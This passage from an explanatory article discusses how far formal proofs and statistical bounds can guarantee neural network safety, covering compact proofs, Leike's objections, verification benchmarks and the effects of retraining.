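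Gross and colleagues found that the more they understood about a network, the less computation their proofs needed. They couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proofs about what the attention layer copies. The main obstacle was what they call *structureless errors*, small irregularities in the weights that fit no explanation. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these errors all shift the output in the same direction. A thousand errors of size 0.01 could shift the output by 10 in that case, whereas errors with random signs would typically shift it by about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, which ARC also tries to compute from a network's weights.

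*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes later use of the method, mainly to judge explanations. A verifier program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. Better explanations should give tighter limits from shorter proofs. This is a useful test for researchers, but a network that finds the largest of a few numbers is much simpler than a language model.

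### How long a proof has to be

In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, a September 2022 post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, alignment researcher Jan Leike raised length as an objection to proving the theorem "this system is fully aligned". For a model the size of GPT-3, he writes, the theorem alone would take at least 175 gigabytes, because it has to specify 175 billion parameters. He puts the number of possible inputs at about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

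Leike's figure is for the length of the statement, and a long statement can have a short proof, so the proof need not be as long as the weights. Suppose a program passes on a model's answer only if the answer is on a list of 100 approved answers. Proving that users never see any other answer requires reading the program and the list, but none of the model's weights.

Even when a proof depends on every weight, a computer can read them all, as it does whenever it runs the model. The verifiers in the competition handled all 138 million parameters of VGG-16. The number of cases is a much bigger problem than the length of the statement, because no one can check 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs separately. Leike himself suggests that researchers might understand every neuron in a model and use that to write "a much more compact proof". Gross and colleagues did this on a very small scale, but structureless errors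 are the main reason to doubt that it will work for a large model.

Compression doesn't remove this difficulty. A code of one bit per parameter would describe a model of GPT-3's size in about 22 gigabytes, but using that code would require repeating the training. The same is true of the short program that determines AlphaZero's weights.

### How far the proved property is from safety

Leike's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a verifier needs an exact specification, and nobody has one for "aligned". He expects developers would have to use a specification learned from people, perhaps another neural network, which would have faults of its own.

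One of the competition's benchmarks is closer to chatbot safety than most. It uses two small networks of about 4,000 parameters each, one that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that it does for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662.

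Neither result applies directly to sentences. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or whether the chatbot answers honestly once the question has been recognised.

The designers reply that a verified network can serve as a filter for a larger system. Its narrow property is useful there if the developer has other evidence for the rest of the system. For machines with a simple physical task, the proved property can be much closer to safety. Another benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a system within its safety limits from every state in a bounded range, not just from states near known examples. The best tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. These systems have at most six state variables, and the proofs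 assume that the equations of motion are correct.

Testing can handle a vaguer property, because "a panel of experts would call this answer harmful" is enough to count failures. But the resulting guarantee is statistical and covers only an average over one distribution of prompts. So far, developers of language models can get a guarantee for every input in some region only if the property is very narrow.

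### After retraining

All of these results describe particular weights, which developers may change every few weeks, so testers need new trials after each change. If the developer keeps training until the model passes the same million prompts, those prompts are no longer an independent sample and the 3/N rule doesn't apply. With a million fresh prompts for each of 52 weekly versions, a developer can have 95% confidence in all 52 limits at once by raising each limit from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁶.

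A robustness certificate also has to be recomputed for every input. Exact verifiers can sometimes avoid a new proof after retraining by proving a property for a whole range of weights. Ladner and colleagues mention that the latest version of one tool, NNV, can do this. The proof holds as long as retraining keeps the weights within the range, but a long training run will probably take them outside it.

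The basic compression theorem holds for every model at once, so after retraining on the same data a developer only has to recalculate the training loss and the code length. A small update adds little to the code. For example, ten million new 4-bit numbers would lengthen a billion-bit code by 4%.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so they are not independent draws from a fixed source. A bound for a pretrained model therefore doesn't carry over to the assistant a company makes from it by reinforcement learning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) develops separate bounds for this stage, which rely on compressing the update extremely tightly.

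Researchers can rerun a compact proof's verifier on the new weights, and the limit it returns will be valid but may be much weaker. In the example with four numbers, suppose retraining reduces the smallest gap between neighbouring scores from 5 to 3. The guaranteed margin falls from 7.8 points to −4.3, and the proof fails even if the network still gets every input right.
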